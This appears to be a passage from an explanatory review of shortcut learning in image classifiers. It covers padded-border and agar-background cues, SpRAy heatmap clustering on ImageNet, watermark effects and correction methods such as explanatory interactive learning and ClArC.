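| Mirror | A reflection of the outer part of the photograph | Falls |
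| Random colour | One random colour per picture | Falls much more than with sky blue, but less than with noise |
| Random noise | A random value for every pixel | Falls the most |

The fall was smaller with random colour than with random noise. Neither is related to sky, but only the colour is smooth, which suggests that smoothness matters. The fall was smaller still with sky blue, which is as smooth as random colour, and this suggests that the colour matters too. Mirroring and cropping are harder to interpret, because a mirrored edge can repeat clouds, and cropping removes the original edge while enlarging everything else.

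In the heatmaps, noise at the border removed the positive score there but left the area of the photograph itself almost unchanged. In two examples, sky-blue padding raised the aeroplane score slightly above the baseline. It also strengthened the bright strip at the border, or produced one where there had been none, although the blue didn't match the sky in the photograph. The network also reacted strongly to the seam between two plain areas of different colour. The team therefore asks whether the padding used in the earlier ImageNet training also had an influence.

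A fall in the aeroplane score is ambiguous, though. Random noise is unlike the borders the network saw in training, so it could lower the score for reasons unrelated to sky, and cropping can cut off part of the plane. A rise is harder to explain this way, since damaging a picture without a plane should hardly make it look more like a picture of one.

The team therefore repeated the test on all the photographs without an aeroplane label. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score, while padding with a suitable constant colour raised it by a comparatively large amount. In the examples, parts of the objects still counted as evidence against "aeroplane", but the plain border counted as evidence for it.

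These photographs also made it possible to test whether the border's position matters. About 3,800 were landscape and needed padding at the top and bottom, and about 900 were portrait and needed it at the sides. Constant-colour padding raised the aeroplane score less on the portrait photographs. This agrees with the aeroplane heatmaps, which have strong scores at the top and bottom borders and weak ones at the left and right.

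Lapuschkin and colleagues explain the difference by how people photograph planes. A camera tilted up at the sky leaves out rooftops and other things near the ground, so the bottom edge is as empty as the top. The mix of picture formats may also contribute. If it was similar in the training photographs, about four fifths of them had padding at the top and bottom, so the network had far fewer side borders to learn from.

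These results are average changes in a score, so they show that the model uses the border as evidence, but not how often the border decides the label or how much of the 88.08% depends on it. The team warns that the model might produce many false alarms if used with a camera that watches the sky. That seems plausible, but testing it would require counting wrong labels on such pictures. Changing the padding only when the model is in use would be a poor fix, because every alternative lowered the average score on real aeroplanes. The developers would have to retrain the network with different padding.

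### Why the background ratio gave no warning

The network's outside-to-inside ratio μ for "aeroplane" was among the lowest of any class, so an analyst using μ to choose classes for inspection would have left this one until near the end. Lapuschkin and colleagues infer that the network uses the border consistently but does not depend mainly on it.

Such a cue can leave the ratio μ unchanged. Suppose 20 pixels on the plane score 0.4 each, while 20 pixels of the surrounding sky and 15 pixels of the padded border score 0.1 each. The average positive score is 0.1 outside the bounding box and 0.4 inside it, so μ is 0.25. Without the border pixels, μ would still be 0.25, because they score the same as the sky pixels. Yet the border supplies 1.5 of the 11.5 units of positive evidence, or 13%.

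The two indicators were reversed for the Fisher vector classifier. Its μ for "aeroplane" was high, but its eigenvalues showed little sign of a problem, and the team noticed the pattern only when they looked more closely at the t-SNE map. The classifier takes pictures of any shape, so it needs no padding. It relied instead on empty, uniform background in the upper half of the photograph, especially the top left quarter. Anything that interrupted this background, whether a tree or part of the plane, counted against "aeroplane".

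The classifier also recognised the planes themselves, presumably by their sharp edges and strong contrast. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the classifier's preference for the upper half to the spatial pyramid, which describes each part of the picture separately.

For "aeroplane", each indicator gave a warning about only one of the two models, so it makes sense to compute both where bounding boxes are available.

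### From a cluster to an intervention

The border cluster only suggested a hypothesis. To test it, the team had to identify what the heatmaps had in common, trace it to a step in preparing the pictures, then change that step and measure the output. The 2026 review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes the general form of such a test as changing one or a few factors while keeping everything else constant. Four of the five alternatives to the copied border come close to this because they replace only the padding. The fifth, cropping, does not, because it also removes part of the photograph.

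In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Anders and colleagues likewise present their software for dataset-wide analysis as a way to move from observing a model to making informed interventions.

*Feature salience*, the study of watermarked cats and dogs, shows what can go wrong without an intervention. It summarised the heatmaps of all the watermarked test images by the single pattern that accounts for most of their variation. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern for every model, even those trained without watermarks. Pixels in the watermarked area scored about twice the image average in all cases.

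The study then compared models trained on images where the watermark predicted the label with models trained on images where it did not. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the watermark's relative score, depending on the attribution method. The type of training explained only 2% or 3%.

Changing the data did separate the models trained with an informative watermark from those trained with an uninformative one. The measure was the probability that a model ranks a random photograph of one animal above a random photograph of the other. When the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs, this probability fell from 0.92 to 0.79 for the models trained with an informative watermark and stayed at 0.89 for the others. The study discards the sign of the attribution scores, so it treats evidence for and against a label alike, but the comparison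 of outputs doesn't depend on that choice.

A smooth band of sky is one of the least conspicuous parts of a picture, so conspicuousness is unlikely to explain the aeroplane border. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the network with LRP-αβ, a variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately. In *Feature salience*, this variant seemed to follow sharp edges more than brightness. That could explain some of the score at the seams between two plain colours, but not the rise in the aeroplane score on pictures without aeroplanes, because the team measured that rise at the network's output.

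The procedure still works only if a cluster appears. The border cluster was small, and Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performs poorly when the groups in a dataset are very unequal in size.

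## Diseased leaves recognised by the material around them

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found that a network was recognising diseased leaves by the gel the leaves lay on. They then retrained it with a penalty for using the gel. Lapuschkin and colleagues had shown that classifiers rely on tags and padded borders, but did not try to train the classifiers to stop using them.

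### Leaf discs on agar

The task was to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves with Cercospora leaf spot, the crop's most destructive leaf disease. The team grew the plants in a greenhouse and sprayed some of them with spores of the fungus. After 9, 14 and 19 days they stamped discs two centimetres wide out of the leaves and laid them on agar gel containing sugar and a plant hormone. Discs from untreated plants served as healthy controls. They recorded each disc with a camera on five consecutive days.

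The hyperspectral camera measured the reflected light for every pixel in many narrow bands, from violet (380 nanometres) into the near infrared (1010 nanometres). The team made colour images from the same recordings by keeping only three bands, one each for red, green and blue. The two sets of images therefore show the same scenes and differ only in how much of the spectrum they contain.

The label "inoculated" means someone had sprayed the plant. Only about half of the inoculated discs had visible spots, and in the colour images a person couldn't tell the others from healthy ones.

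Agar surrounded the leaf in every image, and the agar's average spectrum differed between healthy and inoculated discs. The study doesn't establish why. The fungus or the damaged tissue may have changed the agar, or the plates may have differed from the start. If the fungus changed the agar, the difference is a real sign of infection, but it can't help detect disease in a field, where there is no agar around the leaves.

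The team fine-tuned VGG-16 on the colour images. For the hyperspectral images, they trained a network whose filters also run along the spectrum. They repeated the training five times with different splits, always keeping all the images of a disc on the same side of the split. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a network that gives every image the same label gets 50%. The colour network reached 89% (88% in the text of the paper) and the hyperspectral network reached 99%, which the team found suspicious for such a difficult task.

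### One strategy for each label

The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that works on the last convolutional layer, the last stage at which a network still keeps track of where things are in the picture. This layer consists of a stack of coarse maps $F^1, F^2, \dots$, each of which records where a certain kind of pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class output $f$ over the map's $n$ positions, and adds up the weighted maps:

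$$H = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial F^k_p}$$

Setting negative values to zero leaves only evidence for the class. Unlike LRP scores, these values don't add up to the output. The heatmap is as coarse as the feature maps, but still detailed enough to tell leaf from gel. For the hyperspectral network, the heatmap has a third dimension, which shows which wavelengths mattered.

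The team then grouped the heatmaps with a modified SpRAy. Before building the graph, they applied a Fourier transform to each shrunken heatmap to describe it by its coarse and fine patterns instead of cell by cell. They chose this step because it better separated strategies they had already noticed in single heatmaps. The clustering therefore gave an overview of how widely the model relied on a cue the team already knew about, whereas for the aeroplanes it had revealed the cue.

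The hyperspectral network used a different strategy for each label it predicted. For healthy discs, the score covered large areas of the leaf. For inoculated discs, it lay on the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The colour network used the spots where they were visible, but relied on the background for healthy discs and for many inoculated discs without spots.

Schramowski and colleagues don't report how many images relied on the background. Inoculated discs appear in 1,906 of the 2,410 hyperspectral images, so if every one followed the pattern of its cluster, the agar would account for about four fifths of the predictions, which is a rough upper limit. The agar was part of the main strategy for a whole class, like the water in the boat photographs, rather than being confined to a small outlying cluster.

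### Marking the wrong region

The correction method is called explanatory interactive learning. The model picks an image, predicts a label and shows a heatmap. A person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the evidence is not, the person marks the parts of the image that shouldn't have affected the prediction. The model then trains on this feedback, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied or the budget runs out.

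There are two common ways to use a marked region in training. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026), which applies the approach to photographs of people, still lists the same two.

One way to correct the model is to add counterexamples to the training data. These are copies of an image with the same label but different content in the marked region, either random or taken from other images of the same class. This works with any kind of model. The team tested it on small pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the label in the training images but was random in the test images. Without correction, a simple network scored 97% on the training images and 48% on the test images. One counterexample per training image raised the test score to 82%, and three raised it to 85%.

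The other way is to penalise attribution in the marked region, which also gave 85% on the clothing. The team adapted an existing penalty known as "right for the right reasons". Leaving out the weights that balance the two classes and the usual term against large network weights, training minimises

$$\underbrace{-\sum_n \log \hat{y}_n}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda \underbrace{\sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}$$

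Here $\hat{y}_n$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of image $n$, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability it gives to label $k$. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where the person marked position $d$ as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The $h_{nd}$ are the values in the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the reasons count compared with the answers.

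The effect is simpler to see in the small network with a horse pixel and a tag pixel, whose output had a gradient of 3 for the horse and 3.5 for the tag. If someone marks the tag, the penalty on the output's gradient is λ × 3.5² = 12.25λ, which doesn't include the gradient for the horse. Training lowers the penalty by weakening the connections from the tag to the output.

A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background is always a wrong reason for a prediction. Instead of collecting feedback image by image, the team simulated hers with a mask for every image that covered everything except the leaf, then retrained the networks from their original starting weights.

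That shortcut was possible because a leaf disc on gel is easy to outline in advance. The padded border of the aeroplane pictures would be just as easy to outline, since the developers know where they put it. Someone would have to mark hurdles or water in each photograph. A colour cast covers the whole picture, so there is no region to mark, and a correction through concept activation vectors is more suitable for such cues.

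### What the correction cost

After retraining, the hyperspectral network's heatmaps lay only on the leaf, and for inoculated discs often on the spots it had previously ignored. This is weak evidence by itself, because the penalty acts on the same gradients that the heatmaps are made from, and the team had chosen λ by looking at the heatmaps. They therefore also tested the network on images in which they had painted over the agar with a uniform filling. Balanced accuracy changed as follows:

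| Test images | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, agar replaced by the average of all non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, agar replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered accuracy by four points on the original images, where the agar still reveals the label, and raised it by 6 or 32 points where it doesn't. The uncorrected network's 50% doesn't prove that it had learned nothing about leaves, because it got 81% with the other filling. That filling was the same in every image, so most of this accuracy must have come from the leaf. The average of a whole image mixes leaf and gel into a background that wasn't in the network's training data, which may have led it to assign nearly all the images to one class.

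The difference between the two fillings is more informative, because a network that ignores the background should score the same with both. The uncorrected network's scores differ by 31 points and the corrected network's by 5, so the penalty removed most of the dependence on the background, though perhaps not all. Each position in the last convolutional layer summarises a patch of the image, so positions at the rim of the leaf can carry information about the agar next to it.

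The team also tried removing the agar from the training images, using the whole-image filling, instead of applying the penalty. The resulting network scored 86% on test images with the same filling, slightly more than the corrected network's 82%, but only 56% on the originals, because it had never been trained on images with agar. The corrected network was trained on images with agar and penalised only for using it.

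The correction failed on the colour images. The team tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1000, but none made the network ignore the background in every run. They attribute this to the leaves showing too little useful information in colour images, because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images lack. If that is right, a penalty can move a model to better evidence only when the images contain enough of it.

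Schramowski and colleagues also applied a penalty to the horse photographs from PASCAL VOC, using five of the classes. VGG-16 learned to use the copyright tag, unlike the network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had examined. With the penalty, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Some of that loss is expected because the tag still helps on the test set.

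The leaf results come from one variety of sugar beet, one disease and one camera, with no images from a field or another laboratory. The dataset also has fewer independent samples than images, because the same discs were photographed over several days. The paper describes preparing 18 healthy and 90 inoculated discs, which would give 540 images over five days, but it doesn't explain how the total reached 2,410. At five images per disc, 2,410 images would come from fewer than 500 discs.

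### Trust in a model with wrong reasons

The study tested trust in an online survey, where 106 people watched a simulated AI learn to classify black-and-white pictures of 3 × 3 pixels instead of leaves. They did not correct the AI. A picture was positive if both top corners were white. Over 30 pictures, the AI's accuracy rose from 50% to 70% and then to 100%. One group saw only the predictions and the correct labels. A second group also saw red dots on the two pixels that supposedly mattered most, and the dots settled on the two top corners. A third group saw dots that settled on two pixels at the top right, which did not match the correct rule.

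People who saw the wrong rule trusted the AI significantly less at the end than either of the other groups. Their belief that it had learned the correct rule didn't rise significantly even when its accuracy reached 100%, while the other two groups' belief did. Overall trust didn't differ significantly between people shown correct explanations and people shown none. So people seem to care when an AI gets the right answers for the wrong reasons, at least when the rule is simple enough to check at a glance. These results don't show whether people would, or should, trust a corrected leaf classifier.

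Researchers have paid less attention to how well people correct models. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) points out that most work on explanatory interactive learning deals with algorithms. Its experiments tested whether the order in which users saw an image classifier's errors while debugging it affected their performance and their view of the model.

### Whether a penalty removes the cue

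*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compared several such methods and found that all of them improved accuracy and explanations, although the results differed markedly between tasks. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) found that penalties can fail because a gradient describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of a training image.

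Suppose the agar has brightness $b = 0$ under every healthy disc and $b = 1$ under every diseased one, and the network computes $f(b) = 3b^2 - 2b^3$. The gradient is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero, even though the output depends only on the agar's brightness and rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness does.

Strong smoothing of the model prevents such curves, but Heo and colleagues argue that it also hampers learning from the relevant features. They instead train the model to give the same prediction when the content of the marked region changes, and search for the changes that disrupt the prediction most. Their method is close to the counterexample approach. It becomes less reliable when the marked region is large, as an agar background is, because the most disruptive change is then hard to find. They got their best results by combining the method with the gradient penalty.

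Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, changed the penalty to apply to the largest gradient within a set range of changes to the marked region. One of their six benchmarks is a plant phenotyping dataset, most likely these same leaf images. Without correction, average accuracy was 70.8%, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of images was 52.5%. The plain gradient penalty raised these to 74.5% and 64.8%, and the best version of the new penalty raised them to 82.7% and 82.3%.

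The plain penalty was also erratic, with a standard deviation of about 21 points in worst-group accuracy between runs, compared with 1 point for the best new version. This is consistent with the problems reported for the colour network in the 2020 study. Ghitu and colleagues also report that their approach can work when only a fifth of the training images have marked regions, which would make it more practical where someone has to draw the regions by hand.

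A network may also learn another way to represent a cue after a penalty blocks the first. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines penalties on a single direction in a network's internal representation. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, the network relearned the spurious feature in directions the penalty didn't cover.

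## Ranking a thousand ImageNet classes by how their heatmaps cluster

PASCAL VOC has only twenty classes, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could read the smallest eigenvalues of every class and decide where to look. ImageNet has a thousand classes, most with about 1,300 training photographs. Five eigenvalues per class would make 5,000 numbers, and the aeroplane case showed that the gaps between eigenvalues can hold the useful hint. In a study released as a preprint in 2019 and published in *Information Fusion* in 2022, Anders and colleagues therefore extended SpRAy with a score that ranks the classes automatically, so that an analyst can start at the top of the list.

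### From eigenvalues to a separability score

The extended analysis begins like the original one, with the heatmaps of a class, their neighbour graph and the first few eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. If the analysis keeps $m$ eigenvectors, heatmap $i$ becomes a point $y_i$ with $m$ coordinates, and these points form the spectral embedding of the class. The analysis then clusters the points several times, because nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance. The example code in Anders and colleagues' software paper keeps eight eigenvectors and runs k-means eighteen times, with 2 to 19 clusters.

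K-means always returns as many clusters as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain them. The analysis therefore also has to measure how cleanly the clusters come apart, and it does so with Fisher discriminant analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s. This compares the scatter of the points around the mean of their own cluster with the scatter of the cluster means around the overall mean:

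$$S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in C_k} (y_i - \mu_k)(y_i - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad S_B = \sum_k n_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

Here $C_k$ is the $k$-th cluster, $n_k$ the number of points in it, $\mu_k$ their mean and $\mu$ the mean of all points. Both results are tables with $m$ rows and columns, because points can be widely scattered in one direction and close together in another. Fisher discriminant analysis looks for the direction $w$ in which the clusters are most distinct:

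$$J = \max_w \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

$J$ is large if the clusters are narrow and far apart when projected onto some straight line. The class's separability score τ is the average of $J$ over the different clusterings.

With a single coordinate there is only one direction, so $J$ is just $S_B$ divided by $S_W$. In the earlier example of six heatmaps, three with the score on the animal and three with it on a corner, one eigenvector had the values 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1. With two clusters, the means are 0.853 and −0.853 and the overall mean is 0. This gives

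$$S_B = 6 \times 0.853^2 = 4.37, \qquad S_W = 2 \times (0.147^2 + 0.147^2 + 0.293^2) = 0.258$$

and $J$ = 16.9. For comparison, take six heatmaps whose values are evenly spaced, so that they form no groups at all. The results for two and three clusters are:

| Values | J with two clusters | J with three clusters | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1 | 16.9 | 34.9 | 25.9 |
| 1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, −1 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 7.0 |

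The class with two groups gets the higher τ, as it should. But the evenly spaced values also get a nonzero τ, and $J$ rises with the number of clusters even when there are no real groups. So no particular value of τ marks a class as suspicious, and the score is only useful for comparing classes processed with the same steps and settings.

Computing τ in the embedding rather than on the heatmaps makes it more sensitive to small groups. Suppose 20 of 1,300 heatmaps form a nearly separate piece of the graph. If τ is computed on the heatmaps, these 20 contribute little to $S_B$, which weights each cluster by its size. In the embedding, one eigenvector has large values for those 20 heatmaps and values near zero for the rest. Since all eigenvectors have the same length, this coordinate has about as much total scatter as one that splits the class in half, and nearly all of that scatter is between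 the groups.

### Checking the ranking by hand

A high τ means that the heatmaps of a class fall into distinct groups. A classifier can have several sound strategies for the same class, so none of these groups is necessarily a fault. To test how well τ identifies faulty classes, Anders and colleagues inspected 103 classes by hand: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random.

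They then compared their verdicts with the ranking using ROC curves. An ROC curve follows the ranking from the top down and plots the share of affected classes found so far against the share of unaffected ones. A useless score finds both at the same rate, which gives a diagonal line, while a perfect score finds all affected classes before the first unaffected one. The curves for τ showed that it puts affected classes near the top more often than chance would, but is well short of perfect.

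The sample probably makes τ look somewhat better than it would over all thousand classes. The classes with the highest and lowest τ make up 4% of ImageNet but 39% of the inspected classes, and these are the easiest to tell apart by score. The verdicts also come from people, so any artefact they missed counts as absent.

A class with a low τ may still rely on a background cue, because the clustering can miss cues that support nearly every prediction, as water did for boats, and cues that are very rare or change position between images. Someone who can check only some of the classes should therefore take most of them from the top of the ranking and pick the rest at random.

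### What the clusters contained

The classes that Anders and colleagues examined had faults of several kinds:

| Class | What the images in the cluster had in common |
|---|---|
| Laptop | Identical lids |
| Garbage truck | A watermark |
| Carton | A watermark |
| Stole | The head of a mannequin |
| Mountain bike | A border around the photograph |
| Swimming trunks | The wearer's upper body |

The watermarks are the same kind of artefact as the copyright tag on the horse photographs, in a dataset more than a hundred times as large. The border around the mountain bikes is also a dataset artefact because it is part of the original photographs, unlike the border that padding added to the aeroplane images.

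The laptops are a different case because the lid is part of the laptop, so a model can legitimately look at it. But the images show nearly identical lids, and any model that looks at them will produce nearly identical heatmaps. A tight cluster of this kind therefore mostly reflects the dataset. It still matters, because a network can do well on repeated pictures by memorising them.

A stole is a long scarf or wrap, and mannequin heads appear in the images because of how people photograph stoles for sale. Upper bodies are more closely connected to swimming trunks, because people usually wear trunks without a shirt. A model that relies on the upper body would have trouble with trunks on a hanger and could mistake any shirtless man for an example of the class. Whether that is a fault depends on how the model is used, as with the hurdles in the horse photographs.

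"Swimming trunks" also shows that a person still has to inspect several clusters in a class. When the team ranked the clusters within this class, the first two were harmless and the one with the upper bodies came third. An analyst who checked only the most distinct cluster would have missed it.

The team found a similar pattern in Adience, a collection of face photographs used for estimating age and gender. In one group of predictions, the network relied on the shirt collar. Clothes carry information about age and gender, so using the collar can raise test accuracy, but a system meant to judge faces could then fail when someone changes their shirt. Because the photographs are cropped around the face, the collar appears in roughly the same place near the bottom of each one, which makes it easy for SpRAy to find.

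### How far the carton watermark reaches

Later studies confirmed the watermark of Chinese characters on the cartons and found that it affects more than one network and more than one class. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that many vision models use such a watermark as a cue for "carton". Adding one to ImageNet test photographs lowered the models' accuracy by almost 11 percentage points on average, and lowered that of ResNet-50, a common network, from 76.1% to 49.4%.

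Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for other affected classes. They took 998 ImageNet photographs and made four copies of each, adding a string of seven random characters at a random place in every copy. One copy had Chinese characters, one Latin, one Hindi and one digits. For each of the thousand class outputs in 20 networks, they then measured how well that output alone distinguishes marked from unmarked photographs. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random marked photograph gets a higher output than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 means the output does no better than chance at telling them apart.

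The outputs most sensitive to Latin, Hindi or numeric watermarks belonged to classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is expected. Chinese watermarks had a much stronger effect and affected classes unrelated to text, such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to them. Some outputs had an AUC far below 0.5, so the absence of a watermark counts in favour of those classes.

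An AUC depends only on the order of the outputs. If a watermark raises the score for "broom" by a tiny amount in every photograph, the AUC can be high even though no predicted label changes. Finding 285 sensitive outputs therefore doesn't show that the watermark causes wrong predictions in 285 classes. The accuracy losses in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* are better evidence of harm.

These results also suggest that analysing one class at a time can miss some effects of a watermark. SpRAy can find the watermark in "carton" because many carton photographs carry it. But a watermark can also lower the output for a class whose own photographs have none, and the heatmaps of that class then have no watermark to highlight. Finding such an effect requires adding the watermark to other pictures, which is possible only if one already knows about it, in this case from the cluster of cartons.

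People who search the photographs instead of the heatmaps can make the opposite mistake and suspect marks that the network never sees. Some carton pictures, for example, also have a domain name in a corner, but *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) points out that the usual preprocessing crops out most of these marks. The study also divides a network's internal representation into a few subspaces, sets of directions that each carry a separate part of the evidence, and uses one of them to detect the Chinese watermark. The score in that subspace separated affected from unaffected images with an AUC of 0.909. It gives each image a degree of reliance, while a cluster label gives only a yes or no.

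*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* reports a similar case with the garbage trucks. CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with their captions, judged two garbage truck photographs to be similar because of a logo in the lower left corner. With the logo on every picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learned from pictures alone, relied on the truck itself. The study suggests that training a model to match pictures to captions encourages it to use any text in the picture. If so, a model's reliance on such cues depends on how it was trained as well as on the data, and finding no problem in one network doesn't rule it out in another.

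### Cues that move around the picture

Most of the cues the analysis found appear in a consistent position. The watermark on the trucks and the border around the bikes are in nearly the same place in every picture, and a mannequin's head is usually at the top centre. This is to be expected, because the analysis compares heatmaps cell by cell.

Suppose three heatmaps on a 20 × 20 grid each have their whole score of 1 in a different cell. Two of those cells contain a watermark, and the third contains a wheel. The squared distance between any two of the heatmaps is 1² + 1² = 2, so the two watermark heatmaps are no closer to each other than either is to the wheel heatmap.

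LRP passes through all the layers of a network on its way to the pixels, so an analyst can stop it early and take the scores of a deeper layer. Each channel of a convolutional layer records where one kind of pattern occurs, so adding up its scores over all positions gives one number for how much that pattern contributed to the prediction:

$$R_c = \sum_{p} R_{c,p}$$

where $R_{c,p}$ is the score of channel $c$ at position $p$. Suppose one channel of the layer responds to written characters and another to wheels. The two watermarked pictures now both have the values (1, 0) and the picture with the wheel has (0, 1). The distance between the watermarks is zero, wherever they are.

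For the same reason, clustering by channels can separate the overlapping cues that Delzer and Bender mention, such as a colour cast and a background texture. It also saves computing time, because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels while a full heatmap has 50,176 pixels.

This method has two drawbacks. To interpret a cluster, a person still has to look at the photographs and their pixel heatmaps, because a list of 512 channel scores isn't a picture. The method also depends on how well the channels match the cues. Many channels respond to several things at once, and some simple cues are easier to detect in earlier layers. Nobody can tell in advance which layer is best, so in practice people try several.

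### Describing a cue by a direction

A cluster is a list of images that share a cue, but measuring or removing that cue in other images requires a representation of it inside the network. For this, Anders and colleagues used concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018.

The values of a layer's neurons for one image, called activations, are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. A concept activation vector is a direction in this space that separates images with a given feature from images without it. The vector consists of the weights of a linear classifier trained on the activations to tell the two groups apart. SpRAy provides the groups, because the images in the suspicious cluster have the cue and most other images in the class don't.

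Both groups should come from the same class. If all the images with a mannequin's head showed stoles and all those without one showed trucks, the classifier could separate them by the stole, and the vector would point from trucks to stoles instead of from images without a head to images with one.

Once the vector $v$ is known, the product

$$S = \nabla_a f \cdot v$$

tells how strongly the class output $f$ reacts when the activations $a$ move a little in the direction of the cue. If $S$ is near zero for an image, a slightly stronger cue wouldn't change the prediction.

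A direction that separates two groups well can still be the wrong direction. Take a layer with two channels and four photographs. Channel 1 responds to the cue and also to brightness, while channel 2 responds only to brightness:

| Photograph | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, no cue | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, no cue | 2 | 2 |
| Dark, with cue | 1 | 0 |
| Bright, with cue | 3 | 2 |

Channel 1 minus channel 2 is 0 without the cue and 1 with it. A linear classifier will therefore learn the weights (1, −1), which separate the groups perfectly. But adding the cue to a photograph raises channel 1 by one and doesn't change channel 2, so the true direction of the cue is (1, 0). The classifier's vector is 45 degrees away from that because it uses channel 2 to cancel the brightness.

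*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proposes a different vector that avoids this problem. It divides the covariance between the activations and the cue label $q$ by the variance of the label:

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}$$

When the label is yes or no, this equals the average activation with the cue minus the average without it. In the example, that is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), the correct answer. The study tested both kinds of vector in all convolutional layers of VGG-16 with images of skin lesions, hand X-rays and artificial birds. The images were made in pairs, with and without the cue, so the true direction was known. The new vector was better aligned with that direction, while the classifier's vector separated the groups better, as expected from its purpose.

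*Probing the Probes* (2025) constructs vectors that are deliberately wrong but still separate the groups with fairly high accuracy. Ordinary vectors turned out to be quite similar to these. A vector for "car" also responded to vegetation and road. So a vector meant to describe background cues can itself be influenced by background cues, and the obvious check, accuracy on the two groups, won't reveal it.

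### Adding a cue or projecting it out

With a vector for the cue, Anders and colleagues could try to correct the network. They call their methods Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. Both versions insert an extra step after one layer, which replaces how much of the cue an image has with a fixed amount:

$$h(a) = a - v v^\top a + v v^\top z$$

The vector $v$ has length 1. $v v^\top a$ is the part of the activations $a$ that lies along the cue, and $v v^\top z$ is the corresponding part of a reference point $z$. The part of $a$ at right angles to $v$ does not change.

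In the projective version, $z$ is the average of the images without the cue, so the later layers process every image as if it had no cue. This requires no retraining as long as the network already classifies images without the cue correctly. In the augmentative version, $z$ is the average of the images with the cue, so every image gets it. The network would at first label everything as the affected class, so the later layers have to be retrained. They learn to ignore the cue because it no longer distinguishes between classes. This is similar to the counterexamples in the work on diseased leaves, except that the change happens inside the network and nobody has to mark a region.

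The layers before the extra step must stay fixed during any retraining. Otherwise, as Delzer and Bender explain, the network can move the cue to another direction, and the projection will no longer remove it.

For "stole", the team worked in layer 4. With the cue added to the activations, the score for the true class was 0.48, and the projection restored it to 0.87. The first number is informative, since it shows how the network's answers suffer when activations move in this direction. The second shows less than it seems to, because the same vector served both to add the cue and to remove it. Adding any amount $c$ of the vector and then projecting gives

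$$h(a + c\,v) = a + c\,v - v v^\top a - c\,v + v v^\top z = h(a)$$

The added part cancels completely, as it would for any vector of length 1, including a random one. The restored score of 0.87 therefore measures how well the network performs without the component along $v$, but doesn't show whether $v$ represents mannequin heads. Testing that would require putting real mannequin heads into photographs of other things and checking whether the projection still helps. The team's experiments with coloured digits are a better test because the team planted the cue itself.

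The projection also changes images that never had the cue. In the example with two channels, the correct vector is (1, 0) and the reference point is (1, 1), the average of the two photographs without the cue. The projection moves the bright photograph with the cue from (3, 2) to (1, 2), and the bright photograph without it from (2, 2) to the same point. The two are now indistinguishable, as intended, but both have lost the brightness information in channel 1. If the later layers need that information, accuracy falls. Delzer and Bender note that the method preserves performance on clean images only if the cue and the relevant features lie roughly at right angles in the network's representation, and that this condition may not hold, especially with small datasets.

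Another difficulty, specific to models with many classes, is that a feature can be a background cue for one class and part of the meaning of another. Written characters are irrelevant to a carton but reasonable evidence for a web site. The same projection applies to all thousand classes, so it cannot treat the characters differently for each.

A later variant, published by Dreyer and colleagues in 2024, avoids this. It retrains the network with a penalty on the squared sensitivity $S^2$ and can switch the penalty off for selected classes. The correction of the leaf classifier used the same idea, but with a marked region instead of a direction. According to Delzer and Bender, the variant's developers found that it mostly worked better than adding or projecting out the cue. It still depends on the vector, because a penalty on the wrong direction leaves the cue in place and may suppress something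 the network needs.

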